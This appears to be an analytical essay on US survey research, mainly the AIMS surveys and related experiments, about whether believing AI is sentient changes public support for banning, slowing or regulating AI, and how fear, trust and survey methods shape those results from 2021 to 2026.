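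A milder version of this problem affects "substratism", or prejudice against beings not made of carbon-based material. The survey measured it with the statements that artificial beings always count for less than humans morally and that humans have the right to use them however they want. People with this prejudice may be unwilling to accept that machines feel. They may also dislike mixing humans with machines, and Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* suggests that such prejudice could be one source of support for bans on enhanced humans and hybrids. Substratism could therefore make mind perception and caution look more opposed than they are. But someone who becomes convinced that AI can suffer may reject the prejudice, and adjusting for substratism would then hide part of the effect of belief.

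### Technology anxiety

Technology anxiety is a general tendency to feel nervous about using new technology or about its possible effects on society. It differs from perceived threat, which is a judgement that AI may cause harm. A person can have either without the other. For example, an engineer may think AI is very dangerous without feeling nervous about new technology.

Psychologists have several scales that measure unease about robots and AI. Nomura and colleagues in Japan developed the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, which covers nervousness about dealing with robots, worry about their influence on society, and discomfort with emotional contact with them. Wang and Wang's AI Anxiety Scale covers worries about learning to use AI, losing jobs to it and losing control of it, as well as fear of humanlike machines.

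The robot scale includes a question about whether people would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions. That unease is itself a reason to support a ban on sentient AI, so a correlation between the scale and support for a ban would partly reflect the similarity of the questions. A better measure would cover technology in general, such as new phones or medical devices, and leave out robots and AI. It should also include some reverse-worded statements to correct for agreement bias.

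The 2021 questionnaire and the 2023 supplement contain no scale of technology anxiety. The supplement measured how strongly people felt respect, admiration, compassion, awe, pride and excitement towards AI, but these are all positive or admiring emotions. A low score could mean that someone fears AI or just finds it boring. The perceived threat questions are also a poor substitute for an anxiety scale, because belief in AI sentience may itself make people feel threatened.

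Anxiety about technology could distort the link between belief in AI sentience and support for restrictions in either direction. Anxious people may be quick both to imagine that a machine has feelings and wishes and to support a ban. Anxiety would then raise both belief and support, and could hide a negative link between them. Alternatively, anxious people may find the idea of a feeling machine so unpleasant that they refuse to believe in one, and support a ban to make sure that one never exists. Anxiety would then lower belief, raise support, and create a negative link. The correlations in this table are invented.

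| | Anxiety hides a negative link | Anxiety creates a negative link |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety and belief | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| Anxiety and support for a ban | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| Raw correlation of belief and support | 0 | −0.10 |
| Correlation after adjusting for anxiety | −0.14 | 0 |

In the first case, believers in AI sentience would be less likely to support the ban than equally anxious non-believers, but an analyst who ignored anxiety would see no link and might conclude that belief doesn't matter. In the second case, the analyst would see believers supporting the ban less often, but anxiety would fully explain the difference.

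In the supplement, people who felt more threatened by AI tended to see less mind in language models, which suggests that the second case is more likely. We would expect the opposite if anxious people readily imagined minds in machines. However, perceived threat isn't the same as anxiety, and anxious people could doubt that a chatbot is rational but still suspect that it has feelings.

Some people would support restricting AI even if nobody were anxious about technology. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. Someone who distrusts AI companies, criminals or governments may want strict rules but be comfortable with the technology itself.

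In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. When a policy is this popular, most anxious people and most relaxed people must support it, so neither anxiety nor belief in AI sentience can explain much of the variation in support. People are more divided on bans and slowdowns, so those policies are better for testing whether technology anxiety creates or hides a link between belief and support.

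To run that test, researchers could put a short anxiety scale at the start of a future survey, before any question mentions AI. If the scale came at the end, half an hour of questions about sentient robots might have made some people anxious, especially those who think such robots already exist.

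## Whether seeing AI as sentient changes support for restriction

Unlike background traits such as age or technology anxiety, perceived threat and trust may change when people believe that AI is sentient. If those changes in turn affect support for restriction, adjusting for threat and trust removes part of the effect of belief from the estimate.

### Paths from belief to policy

Believing that AI is sentient may raise support for restricting it by increasing fear of AI or sympathy for it, and may lower support by increasing trust. Fear may also lead to belief, because someone who already finds AI frightening may be quicker to imagine that it has a mind. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) cites earlier research in which people who felt that AI strongly threatened human identity saw more mind in it. If fear comes first, it confounds the relationship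 between belief and support for restriction, and the analyst should adjust for it.

The choice makes a big difference in real data. *World-Making* pools the main AIMS waves of 2021 and 2023, with 2,401 respondents, and gives these correlations:

| | Perceived threat | Support for the three bans in the caution index |
|---|---|---|
| Mind perception (four items) | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Perceived threat | | 0.47 |

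Mind perception has a correlation of -0.15 with feeling threatened by AI, which has a correlation of 0.47 with support for the bans. Multiplying the two gives -0.07, so threat could account for more than half of the -0.12 correlation between mind perception and support for the bans. Adjusting for threat with the partial correlation formula reduces that correlation to about -0.06. The adjusted figure leaves out half of the effect if seeing a mind in AI makes people feel less threatened, but it is the better figure if feeling threatened makes people deny that AI has a mind. Both explanations fit the three correlations, so an analyst with only this data should report the link with and without the adjustment.

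These figures also show that the negative link between mind perception and caution isn't limited to the 2023 supplement, but the link is weak and may be recent. If the two were unrelated in 2021, as that year's report suggested, their correlation in 2023 must have been about -0.25 to give a pooled figure of -0.12. The link may also have little to do with feelings, because half of the mind perception index is about reasoning.

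*World-Making* uses support for bans to predict what people expect from a future with sentient AI, not the other way round. Among otherwise similar people, those with stronger support for the bans expected slightly more cruelty towards sentient AIs (standardised coefficient 0.05). Pauketat and colleagues suggest that these people may recognise that developing such AI could lead to cruelty. That would fit supporting bans out of sympathy for AIs, but the coefficient is tiny, and stronger supporters were no more likely to say that reducing the share of unhappy AIs would be important (-0.01).

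### From fear and trust to support for restriction

The evidence is much stronger for the second half of the fear and trust paths, from those feelings to policy views. Bullock and colleagues used the 2023 supplement to predict two outcomes. Support for slowing AI was the average response to three statements, on public campaigns to slow AI, regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation (reversed). Support for bans was the average response to the statements on banning smarter-than-human AI, very large data centres and sentient AI. Neither outcome includes cyborgs, so both measure support for restriction better than the caution index does.

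The team added predictors to its model in stages. Demographic traits, political orientation and exposure to AI explained 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 6% of the variation in support for bans. Adding trust raised these figures to 28% and 20%, and adding perceived risk raised both to 46%. The table shows how the coefficients for trust changed when the team added perceived risk. The coefficients are standardised, so -0.37 means that support was 0.37 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in trust.

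| Predictor | Slowing AI, without risk | Slowing AI, with risk | Bans, without risk | Bans, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |

The coefficients for trust in AI technologies fell by half or more. Trust in AI companies also appears unrelated to support for bans in the final model, but Bullock and colleagues suggest that it may matter mostly because it changes how risky AI seems. A coefficient for belief in sentience could shrink or disappear in the same way.

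Adjusting for other variables can even reverse a result. People who said they trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI (a correlation of -0.28), but they also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself more. Once the team held those kinds of trust and demographic traits constant, trust in governments predicted slightly more support for slowing AI (0.09). "Trust" is therefore too broad a term to explain how belief in AI sentience might affect policy views. If believers in AI sentience trust AI more, we would expect them to want less restriction. If they also trust governments more, that would slightly offset the effect.

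The link with trust may also be fairly new. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), based on a survey of 2,000 Americans, found that people's trust in various organisations to develop and manage AI did not predict their support for developing it. But the difference may come from the questions rather than a change over time, because that survey measured trust in organisations, whereas trust in the technology itself had the largest trust coefficients in 2023.

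Agreement bias probably makes the coefficients for perceived risk a bit too high, because none of the risk or ban statements is reverse-worded. The slowing measure includes a reverse-worded statement, which may partly explain its lower coefficient (0.49 against 0.59). The team checked for this kind of distortion by testing whether a single factor explained most of the variation in the answers. It explained 37%, below the usual limit of 50%, but the team acknowledges that this check can't rule the problem out.

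These models included neither mind perception nor belief in sentience, but the supplement contains the answers needed to add both. An analyst could test whether believers see more risk and feel more trust, then estimate the gap in support between believers and others with and without controlling for risk and trust. This would not show which attitude came first, and Bullock and colleagues call for experiments to find out.

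### Experiments with a sentient assistant

Pauketat and colleagues ran four such experiments for *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, with 2,702 American adults recruited through Prolific. Participants read different, randomly assigned descriptions of Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and summarises information.

In the sentient version, Corion had moods and emotions and felt intense pleasure when a breeze cooled the room. In the non-sentient version, it felt nothing. In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on at any time, and it decided to stop doing maths and read about wind and heat instead. In the non-autonomous version, it stayed off until someone turned it on. Everyone then read about Corion's boss telling it that it was being blamed for a mistake and had to work overtime.

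The team had first run three pilot studies with 374 people to find out what "autonomy" and "sentience" mean to the public. People associated autonomy with independence and making one's own choices. They associated sentience mostly with feelings, but also with self-awareness, human-like intelligence and free will, so to many people a sentient AI is also one that makes its own decisions.

After reading about Corion, participants rated its mind, sentience and autonomy. They then answered questions about AI in general, including how harmful it may be, how people should treat it, and whether they supported the three bans in the caution index. The experiments therefore measured a policy preference, but none of the questions was about slowing AI development or regulating it.

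The table gives the effects in standard deviations. The figures for the last two experiments are conversions from the published test statistics.

| What the team varied | Participants | Effect of | Perceived threat | Support for treating AI well | Support for the three bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only | 254 | Autonomy | +0.28 | +0.44 | no clear effect |
| Sentience only | 256 | Sentience | +0.32 | +0.24 (not quite significant) | +0.30 |
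| Both, with the words "autonomy" and "sentience" as labels | 741 | Autonomy | +0.24 | +0.22 | no clear effect |
| | | Sentience | no clear effect | +0.41 | −0.15 |
| Both, without labels | 1,451 | Autonomy | +0.11 | +0.24 | no clear effect |
| | | Sentience | no clear effect | +0.28 | no clear effect |

Describing Corion as sentient had its clearest effect on moral consideration. It made people more supportive of treating AIs well and, in all three experiments that varied sentience, more likely to say that considerations of fairness apply to AIs. The effects were small to medium, but they concerned AIs in general, even though participants had read about only one fictional assistant.

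The results for bans conflict. Support rose by 0.30 standard deviations (about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale) when the team varied only sentience. It fell by 0.15 standard deviations when the team varied both traits and labelled them, and didn't change in the largest experiment, which had 1,451 people. Weighting the three results by sample size gives an average effect of about -0.01, with a margin of error of ±0.08. The true margin is wider, because the results differ by more than chance would normally explain. But if describing an AI as sentient had a large and general effect on support for these bans, the largest experiment should have detected it.

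Pauketat and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect reversed between the sentience-only experiment and the labelled one. One is that ChatGPT came out between the two experiments and changed the news about AI. The other is that the labels may have confused people who think of sentience and autonomy as one thing. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that the original increase did not return when the team removed the labels.

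#### Sentience, autonomy and threat

In the sentience-only experiment, describing Corion as sentient raised ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points out of 100, or 1.64 standard deviations. The effect was much smaller, about 0.4 standard deviations, in the two experiments where participants were also told whether Corion was autonomous.

This probably explains why sentience made AI seem more threatening in only one experiment. When participants read only about feelings, they could assume that Corion also made its own decisions, which makes a machine easier to fear. When the team told participants how autonomous Corion was, adding feelings did not make AI seem more harmful. Exploratory analyses also support the idea that sentience makes AI seem more autonomous and therefore more threatening. So if people who believe AI is sentient fear it more, this may be because they think it acts independently,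 not because they think it can suffer.

Autonomy can't easily explain the rise in support for bans, though, because it had no clear effect on that support in any experiment. The researchers also found no good evidence that perceived autonomy led to policy support. This is surprising because autonomy did raise perceived threat, which correlated with ban support at between 0.45 and 0.58 across the four experiments. The researchers cite earlier research in which describing robots as autonomous increased support for halting robotics research.

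But the experiments could easily have missed an effect of perceived threat on support for bans. In the autonomy-only experiment, threat rose by 0.28 standard deviations. If its whole correlation of 0.51 with ban support were causal, support would rise by 0.14 standard deviations (0.28 × 0.51), which is less than that experiment's margin of error of about ±0.25. The same calculation gives an expected rise of 0.11 in the labelled experiment and 0.06 in the largest one, both also smaller than the margins of error. Fear may well lead people to support bans, but the descriptions raised threat too little for these experiments to detect the effect.

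#### From Corion to real AI

Participants knew nothing about Corion except what the researchers told them, and they could accept that this fictional assistant has feelings without changing their minds about ChatGPT. Concluding that belief in current AI sentience has no effect on policy views assumes that people react to a story about a sentient machine as they would to discovering that such machines already exist, but the discovery would probably matter more to them.

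The details of the story could also affect the results. Corion enjoyed the breeze and had an unfair boss, so participants may have found Corion sympathetic. If the sentient assistant had felt rage after the same workday, participants might have been more afraid and more supportive of bans. The comparison group also read that Corion definitely could not feel, which is a stronger statement than most people hear about real chatbots.

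Two of the three bans concern altered humans, as in the main AIMS survey. The team repeated its analysis without the third, on sentient AI, and got consistent results. If that also applies to the rise in the sentience-only experiment, reading about a machine's feelings made people more opposed to cyborgs, which looks more like general unease than a judgement about sentient AI. These experiments did not test whether the description would change support for slowing AI or regulating AI companies.

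Prolific participants also see less risk in AI and have less moral concern for it than the wider public, according to Pauketat and colleagues' comparison with the main AIMS sample. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the effects could be larger or smaller in people who start out more worried.

### Whether people trust a chatbot they think is conscious

The trust path works only if people who see AI as sentient trust it more. Colombatto and colleagues tested something close to this with 410 American adults in July and August 2024. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, and also rated its capacity for 20 mental states such as happiness, guilt, memory and planning.

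They also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, and could change their answer. The advice came from earlier participants' answers, which let the researchers control its accuracy. Participants switched 58% of the time when the advice conflicted with their answer.

People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious did not follow its advice more often. The correlation was slightly negative (-0.10), with strong statistical evidence against a positive one. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence followed its advice more, while those who credited it with more emotions and other experiences followed it a little less. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that an emotional AI may seem volatile or biased, which is undesirable in a source of facts.

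When the researchers asked participants how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice in general, the result was the opposite. Those who thought it was more conscious reported more trust, with a correlation of 0.25. Perhaps they felt warmly towards ChatGPT but doubted its accuracy on factual questions, such as the population of Colombia.

For policy views, reported trust is probably more relevant than trust shown in behavior, because the AIMS trust questions also ask people what they think (for example, whether they trust chatbots). In the supplement, trust in AI technologies correlated at -0.38 with support for bans and -0.46 with support for slowing AI. If trust were the only connection between seeing AI as conscious and policy views, we would expect seeing AI as conscious to correlate at about 0.25 × (-0.38) = -0.10 with support for bans and -0.12 with support for slowing AI. These are close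 to the -0.12 that *World-Making* reports between mind perception and support for its own set of bans.

That calculation combines two samples and different questions, so it shows only that an effect through trust could be large enough to matter. The study had no questions about policy. It also didn't vary how conscious ChatGPT seemed to people, so their other traits could explain the link with trust. More frequent users of companion apps such as Replika thought ChatGPT was more conscious, while use of ordinary chatbots had no clear link to such beliefs. Someone who enjoys talking to an AI companion may be inclined both to trust AI and to see consciousness in it.

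### Adding the word "sentient"

In 2023, 71% of respondents to the main survey agreed that *sentient* AIs deserve respect, while 56% of respondents to the supplement agreed that AIs in general do. This 15-point gap looks like the result of a simple experiment on the word "sentient".

But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two surveys. The supplement's many questions about danger may have raised support for the ban on sentient AI and made people less inclined to respect AI. That would widen the gap even if the word "sentient" had no effect.

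The word probably has some effect. The gap between 71% and 56% is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, near the top of the range in the Corion experiments. In those experiments, describing the AI as sentient raised support for treating AIs well by 0.24 to 0.41 standard deviations, and random assignment rules out differences between surveys as the cause. The surrounding questions may explain some of the 15-point gap, but they need not explain all of it.

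Researchers could test the effect of the wording by giving everyone the same questionnaire but including the word "sentient" for only a random half. On restriction, they could ask one half about a ban on "advanced AI" and the other about a ban on "advanced, sentient AI". This would show whether people want to restrict sentient AI more than other AI, but not whether people who think AI is already sentient want more restriction, because respondents can answer a question about sentient AI without believing that any exists.

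### An experiment that could settle the question

To test whether belief affects policy views, researchers need to change what people believe about real AI systems. They could randomly assign participants to read the best arguments that some current AI may be sentient, the best arguments that none is, or an article on an unrelated subject, such as the history of computer chess. The arguments should be real so that nobody is misled.

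All three groups should also read the same short description of what current AI can do, how independently it acts and how companies control it. Otherwise the arguments for sentience could make AI seem more powerful or autonomous, as the description of Corion did, and any change in policy views might come from that impression rather than from belief in sentience.

The participants would then say whether they support each of five policies: slowing AI, regulating it more strictly, banning smarter-than-human AI, banning the development of sentient AI, and setting rules on how companies treat AI. It is important to ask about all five because belief in AI sentience could affect support for each one differently. Questions about sentience, fear and trust should come after the policy questions, so that they don't influence the policy answers.

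The biggest practical problem is sample size, because few people will change their minds about AI sentience after reading one article. Suppose the arguments for sentience raise the share of believers from 17% to 32%, and becoming a believer makes a person 10 percentage points more likely to support a ban. Support in the whole group rises by only 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the researchers would need about 15,000 people in each group.

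Researchers could use fewer participants if they also asked the same people about the policies a week or two beforehand. If the earlier and later answers correlated at 0.8, about 5,400 people per group would be enough, because researchers could adjust for most of the differences that existed before anyone read the articles. A more persuasive text would help even more, since doubling the number of people who change their minds cuts the required sample by three-quarters.

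To estimate the effect of belief, the researchers would divide the change in support by the change in belief. In the example, dividing 1.5 points by 0.15 gives the 10 points. This works only if the articles affect policy views solely through belief in sentience, so the description of AI's abilities has to be the same for everyone.

Finding out why belief matters would take a second random assignment, in which half of each group also reads convincing evidence that the AI systems in question can't harm anyone. Measuring fear after people have read the articles isn't enough, since people who worry easily may report more fear and support more restriction whatever they read. If the arguments for sentience raised support for restriction only among people who had not read the reassurance, fear would be the likely reason. If support rose just as much among the reassured, sympathy for the machines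 would become a more plausible explanation, especially if those people also wanted stricter rules on how companies treat AI.

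## What changed between 2021 and 2026

Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose by 11 points between the first and the latest AIMS waves, while the share of Americans who think sentient AI already exists barely changed. People also became more worried about harm from AI and less willing to protect sentient AIs.

Most of the 2021 figures below come from Pauketat and colleagues, and most of the 2026 figures come from Sentience Institute's press release. The rest of the 2026 figures come from Gault's article for the news site 404 Media, *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (2026). The table has no column for 2025 because the press release mainly compares 2021 with 2026.

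| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think some existing AI is sentient | 18% | 18.8% | 17% | 17% |
| Support the sentience ban | 57.7% | 61.5% | 66% | 68.9% |
| AI may harm future generations | 69.2% | – | – | 82% |
| AIs should be subservient to humans | 80.1% | – | – | 85% |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 74.9% | 71% | – | 64% |
| Support welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59.0% | – | – | 51% |
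| Sentient AIs belong in the moral circle | 48.3% | – | – | 37% |
| Support legal rights for sentient AIs | 37.2% | 38% | – | 31% |
| Rating of current AIs' feelings (0 to 100) | 33.7 | higher | – | about the 2021 level |

The rise in support for the ban is too large to be due to chance. The margin of error on a change between two waves is about ±4.5 points. Support rose only three to five points from one column to the next, so no single increase would be convincing alone, but the total rise is well outside the margin.

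These percentages leave out people with no opinion on the ban, who were 17% of respondents in 2021. If between 10% and 17% had no opinion in 2026, support among all respondents rose from 48% to somewhere between 57% and 62%.

### Why more belief can't explain more support

If believers support the ban more than other people do, national support will rise as belief spreads. The size of this effect is the change in the share of believers multiplied by the gap in support between believers and everyone else. We can work out the largest effect that the AIMS figures allow:

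1. The measured share of believers fell by one point, from 18% to 17%. Allowing for sampling error, the true share could have risen by about two points.
2. The gap in support was at most 52 points in 2021. Even if every believer backed the ban, 48% of everyone else must have backed it too, to bring the total to 57.7%.
3. Two more believers per 100 people, with a gap of 52 points, would add 0.02 × 52, or about one point.

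Growth in the number of believers therefore explains at most about one of the 11 points. The rest must come from higher support among believers, everyone else, or both.

Ratings of AI's feelings also followed a different trend from support for the ban. They rose between 2021 and 2023 and had fallen back by 2026, but support for the ban rose another seven points after 2023. If people had backed the ban because they thought AI had feelings, support should have fallen too.

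### What the totals can hide

Belief may still affect who supports the ban. The four scenarios below are invented, but each matches the real totals for 2021 and 2026.

| Scenario | Support among believers | Support among everyone else | Gap in 2021 | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups change equally | 58% → 69% | 58% → 69% | 0 | 0 |
| Only non-believers change | 58% → 58% | 58% → 71% | 0 | −13 |
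| Only believers change | 30% → 94% | 64% → 64% | −34 | +30 |
| The groups move in opposite directions | 70% → 50% | 55% → 73% | +15 | −23 |

The third scenario is implausible because believers are such a small group that their support would have to triple. The fourth is easier to imagine. Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the AIMS researchers, told Gault that he expects a growing divide between people who care about AI and people who flatly oppose it. If believers are more likely to be in the first group, their support for a ban could fall while the national figure rises.

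The kinds of people who believe AI is sentient may also have changed, even though their share held steady at 17%. The AI they have in mind may have changed too, from a humanoid robot in 2021 to the chatbot they confide in now. Chatbots could have convinced some people that AI is sentient and led an equal number to stop believing it. AIMS doesn't follow individuals, so it can't show whether this happened.

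### Whether the waves are comparable

Recruiting a different kind of respondent can change AIMS results almost as much as the five years from 2021 to 2026 did. In the 2024 comparison by Pauketat and colleagues, the main sample and the Prolific sample differed significantly on 82% of the items. Support for the sentience ban was nine points lower in the Prolific sample. The table gives each sample's average on the six indices compared.

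| Index | Main sample | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Mind perception (0 to 100) | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Moral concern for specific kinds of AI | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Concern for the treatment of sentient AIs (1 to 7) | 3.98 | 3.79 |
| Support for protecting sentient AIs (1 to 7) | 3.81 | 3.58 |
| Caution index (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 4.51 |
| Perceived threat (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 4.47 |

The trend in AIMS differs from the false trend that could have appeared if the main survey had gradually drawn in more people like Prolific's members. The Prolific sample scored lower on all six indices, whereas in AIMS fear and support for the ban rose between 2021 and 2026 while concern for AIs fell. A change in agreement bias can't explain this pattern either, because people who agree with everything raise the figures for both the ban and respect.

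The 2021 wave is the weakest point of comparison because it needed heavier weighting than later waves and Pauketat and colleagues had to adjust their sampling plan during fieldwork. Even without that wave, ban support rose by about seven points between 2023 and 2026, with a margin of about ±4 points.

#### Which early changes were significant

Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 items and indices from the 2023 wave with their 2021 values. Nine changes were still significant after they corrected for the number of tests. These included increases in perceived threat, mind perception (particularly analytical thinking), exposure to stories about AI, moral concern for animal-like companion robots, and the estimated likelihood of sentient AI within 100 years.

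The rise in support for the sentience ban and the fall in respect for sentient AIs were not among the nine. Both continued in later waves, so they were probably the start of real trends that the 2023 sample was too small to confirm. The higher ratings for AI's emotions and feelings were temporary.

Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, the press release on the 2023 results, nevertheless described the increase in support for bans as significant, perhaps because it also drew on the supplement. It put support for the sentience ban at 69%, the supplement's figure, and reported that 20% of people thought some AIs were already sentient. Comparing this release with the 2026 release would therefore hide the rise in support and exaggerate the fall in belief.

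#### The question about years

The median guess for how long it will take AI to become sentient fell from 10 years in 2021 to five years in 2023. The reversed answer codes may have contributed to the fall, because some people in 2021 may have typed the code for "never" when they meant "already".

In 2023, 70 of every 100 people gave a future date. If half of the people who said "already" that year had been counted as "never", the median would have moved from about the 25th-earliest of those 70 dates to about the 30th. Because people tend to guess round numbers such as 5 and 10, a small move like that can change the median by several years. Pauketat and colleagues found that the drop was not statistically significant. The code change doesn't affect the trends in belief or ban support, which come from other questions.

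#### How the press reported the results

Respondents rated the statement that robots or AIs *may* be harmful to future generations. The statement didn't mention sentience, but Gault writes that more than 82% of respondents believed sentient machines *will* be harmful to humans. This wording makes it sound as if people fear AI because it might be sentient, but someone could agree with the statement because they expect AI to spread misinformation or cause unemployment.

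### Whether fear reduces moral concern

The AIMS team suspects that Americans are becoming less concerned about the welfare of AIs because they are more afraid of AI. Janet Pauketat, who leads the survey, and her colleagues raised the possibility of such a trade-off in 2023. In the 2026 press release, she said that growing worry about harm may have drastic consequences for how people treat advanced AIs, and that people are reacting against giving sentient AIs moral consideration as if such AIs already existed.

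Fear of AI could plausibly have reduced respect for AIs. Legal rights could make a machine harder to switch off, so a person who fears AI has a reason to oppose such rights. In the 2023 supplement, people who felt more threatened also tended to show less concern for AIs. But the effect of fear would have to be extremely strong to explain the whole decline in respect.

If opinions roughly follow a bell curve, the average opinion shifted by about 0.41 standard deviations as expected harm rose from 69% to 82%, and by about 0.31 as respect fell from 75% to 64%. Fear could have caused all of that fall only if each standard deviation of extra fear lowered respect by 0.76 standard deviations (0.31 / 0.41). Attitudes in AIMS are rarely that closely related. Perceived threat correlated at only -0.15 with mind perception in the pooled data from 2021 and 2023. If fear had an effect of that size on respect,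 it would explain about two of the 11 points.

Fear does much better as an explanation for the ban. Perceived threat correlated at 0.47 with support for the three bans in the caution index. If that correlation were entirely causal, a 0.41 rise in fear would increase support by 0.41 × 0.47 = 0.19 standard deviations, or about seven of the 11 points. The true effect could well be smaller, because agreement bias inflates this correlation. (The same bias hides part of any negative link between fear and respect, so fear may explain somewhat more than two points there.)

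The Prolific comparison is also hard to reconcile with the trade-off. Prolific respondents felt less threatened by AI than the main sample did, yet they showed less moral concern for AIs, so fear can't be the main reason for their lower concern.

Another possibility is that the words "sentient robots/AIs" bring different things to mind than they did in 2021. Back then, many people probably pictured a likeable robot from a film. Someone who now pictures their bank's complaints chatbot may find it odd to say that it deserves respect, even though the question specifies a sentient AI. Anthis made a similar point to Gault, saying that AI is no longer just science fiction to people and has become a personal and political issue.

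The survey can be used to test this because it also includes questions about how much moral concern people should show for particular kinds of AI, such as human-like companion robots and exact digital copies of human brains. These descriptions are more specific, so people have less room to imagine different things. If fear caused the decline, concern for these AIs should have fallen too, but if people are just picturing something different, it should have fallen less, if at all. Between 2021 and 2023, concern for several specific kinds of AI rose while support for protecting sentient AIs in general fell slightly, which fits the second explanation. Most of those changes were too small to be significant, though, so the 2026 answers would be a much better test.

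### More experience with AI

Americans use AI far more than they did in 2021. Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 65% of adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. In the same survey, 69% said that AI would weaken the bonds between people. According to the subheading of Gault's article, the more people interact with AI, the more they dislike it.

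The AIMS figures for 2024 don't support this as a general rule. Pauketat and colleagues estimated how much of each gap between the main and Prolific samples came from differences in exposure to AI, meaning stories about it and interactions with it. People with more exposure were less cautious, felt less threatened and showed more concern for how AIs are treated. If exposure had the same effect over time, its growth since 2021 would have reduced support for the bans and increased respect for AIs, but support rose and respect fell.

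The results for perceived threat are less clear. The team also counted experiences such as talking with an AI or discussing AI with friends, and people who had more of them felt *more* threatened. These people were also more concerned about the treatment of AIs, so these experiences can't easily explain the decline in respect either.

However, people who used AI a lot in 2024 had often chosen to, while many who have started since may use it because their employer expects them to. These newer users could react quite differently. Comparing them with long-standing users in the 2026 wave would help show whether they do, but AIMS would need to include a question on when people started using AI.

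### Jobs, data centres and politics

Many worries about AI have nothing to do with whether it can feel. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Among people with jobs, 41% were worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, found that Americans were generally more concerned about people misusing AI, such as for crime or surveillance, than about AI "going rogue".

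These worries could explain much of the rise in perceived threat, because a person who expects to lose their job to AI can say that AI may harm them. They explain support for a ban on *sentient* AI less clearly, since a data centre uses as much electricity whether or not the AI it runs is sentient. They could increase support for that ban only if people who are fed up with AI support almost any restriction on it.

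There is some evidence of such a general mood. Between 2021 and 2023, support for banning sentient AI rose by 3.8 points, compared with 2.4 points for banning AI-enhanced humans and 3.2 points for banning robot-human hybrids. Each change is within the margin of error, but if people had become worried about machine feelings in particular, support for the first ban should have risen clearly more than support for the other two.

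The timing suggests that the news of 2026 was not the main cause. About three-quarters of the total rise in support for the sentience ban had happened by the end of 2024, when support stood at 66%. Data centres and restrictions on AI became major election issues only later. For example, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) describes a September poll on a bill in Congress that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Earlier news about jobs and AI risk could still have contributed.

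Party politics probably contributed little to the rise up to 2024. The Prolific sample was more liberal than the main one, but this explained only 2.3% of the gap between them on the caution index. That implies that very liberal and very conservative people who are otherwise alike differ by roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

Politics may now have more influence on support for the sentience ban. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats were worried about AI and their jobs, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. If this divide has spread to the ban, support should have risen mostly among liberals since 2024. AIMS records political orientation, so analysts can check whether it did.
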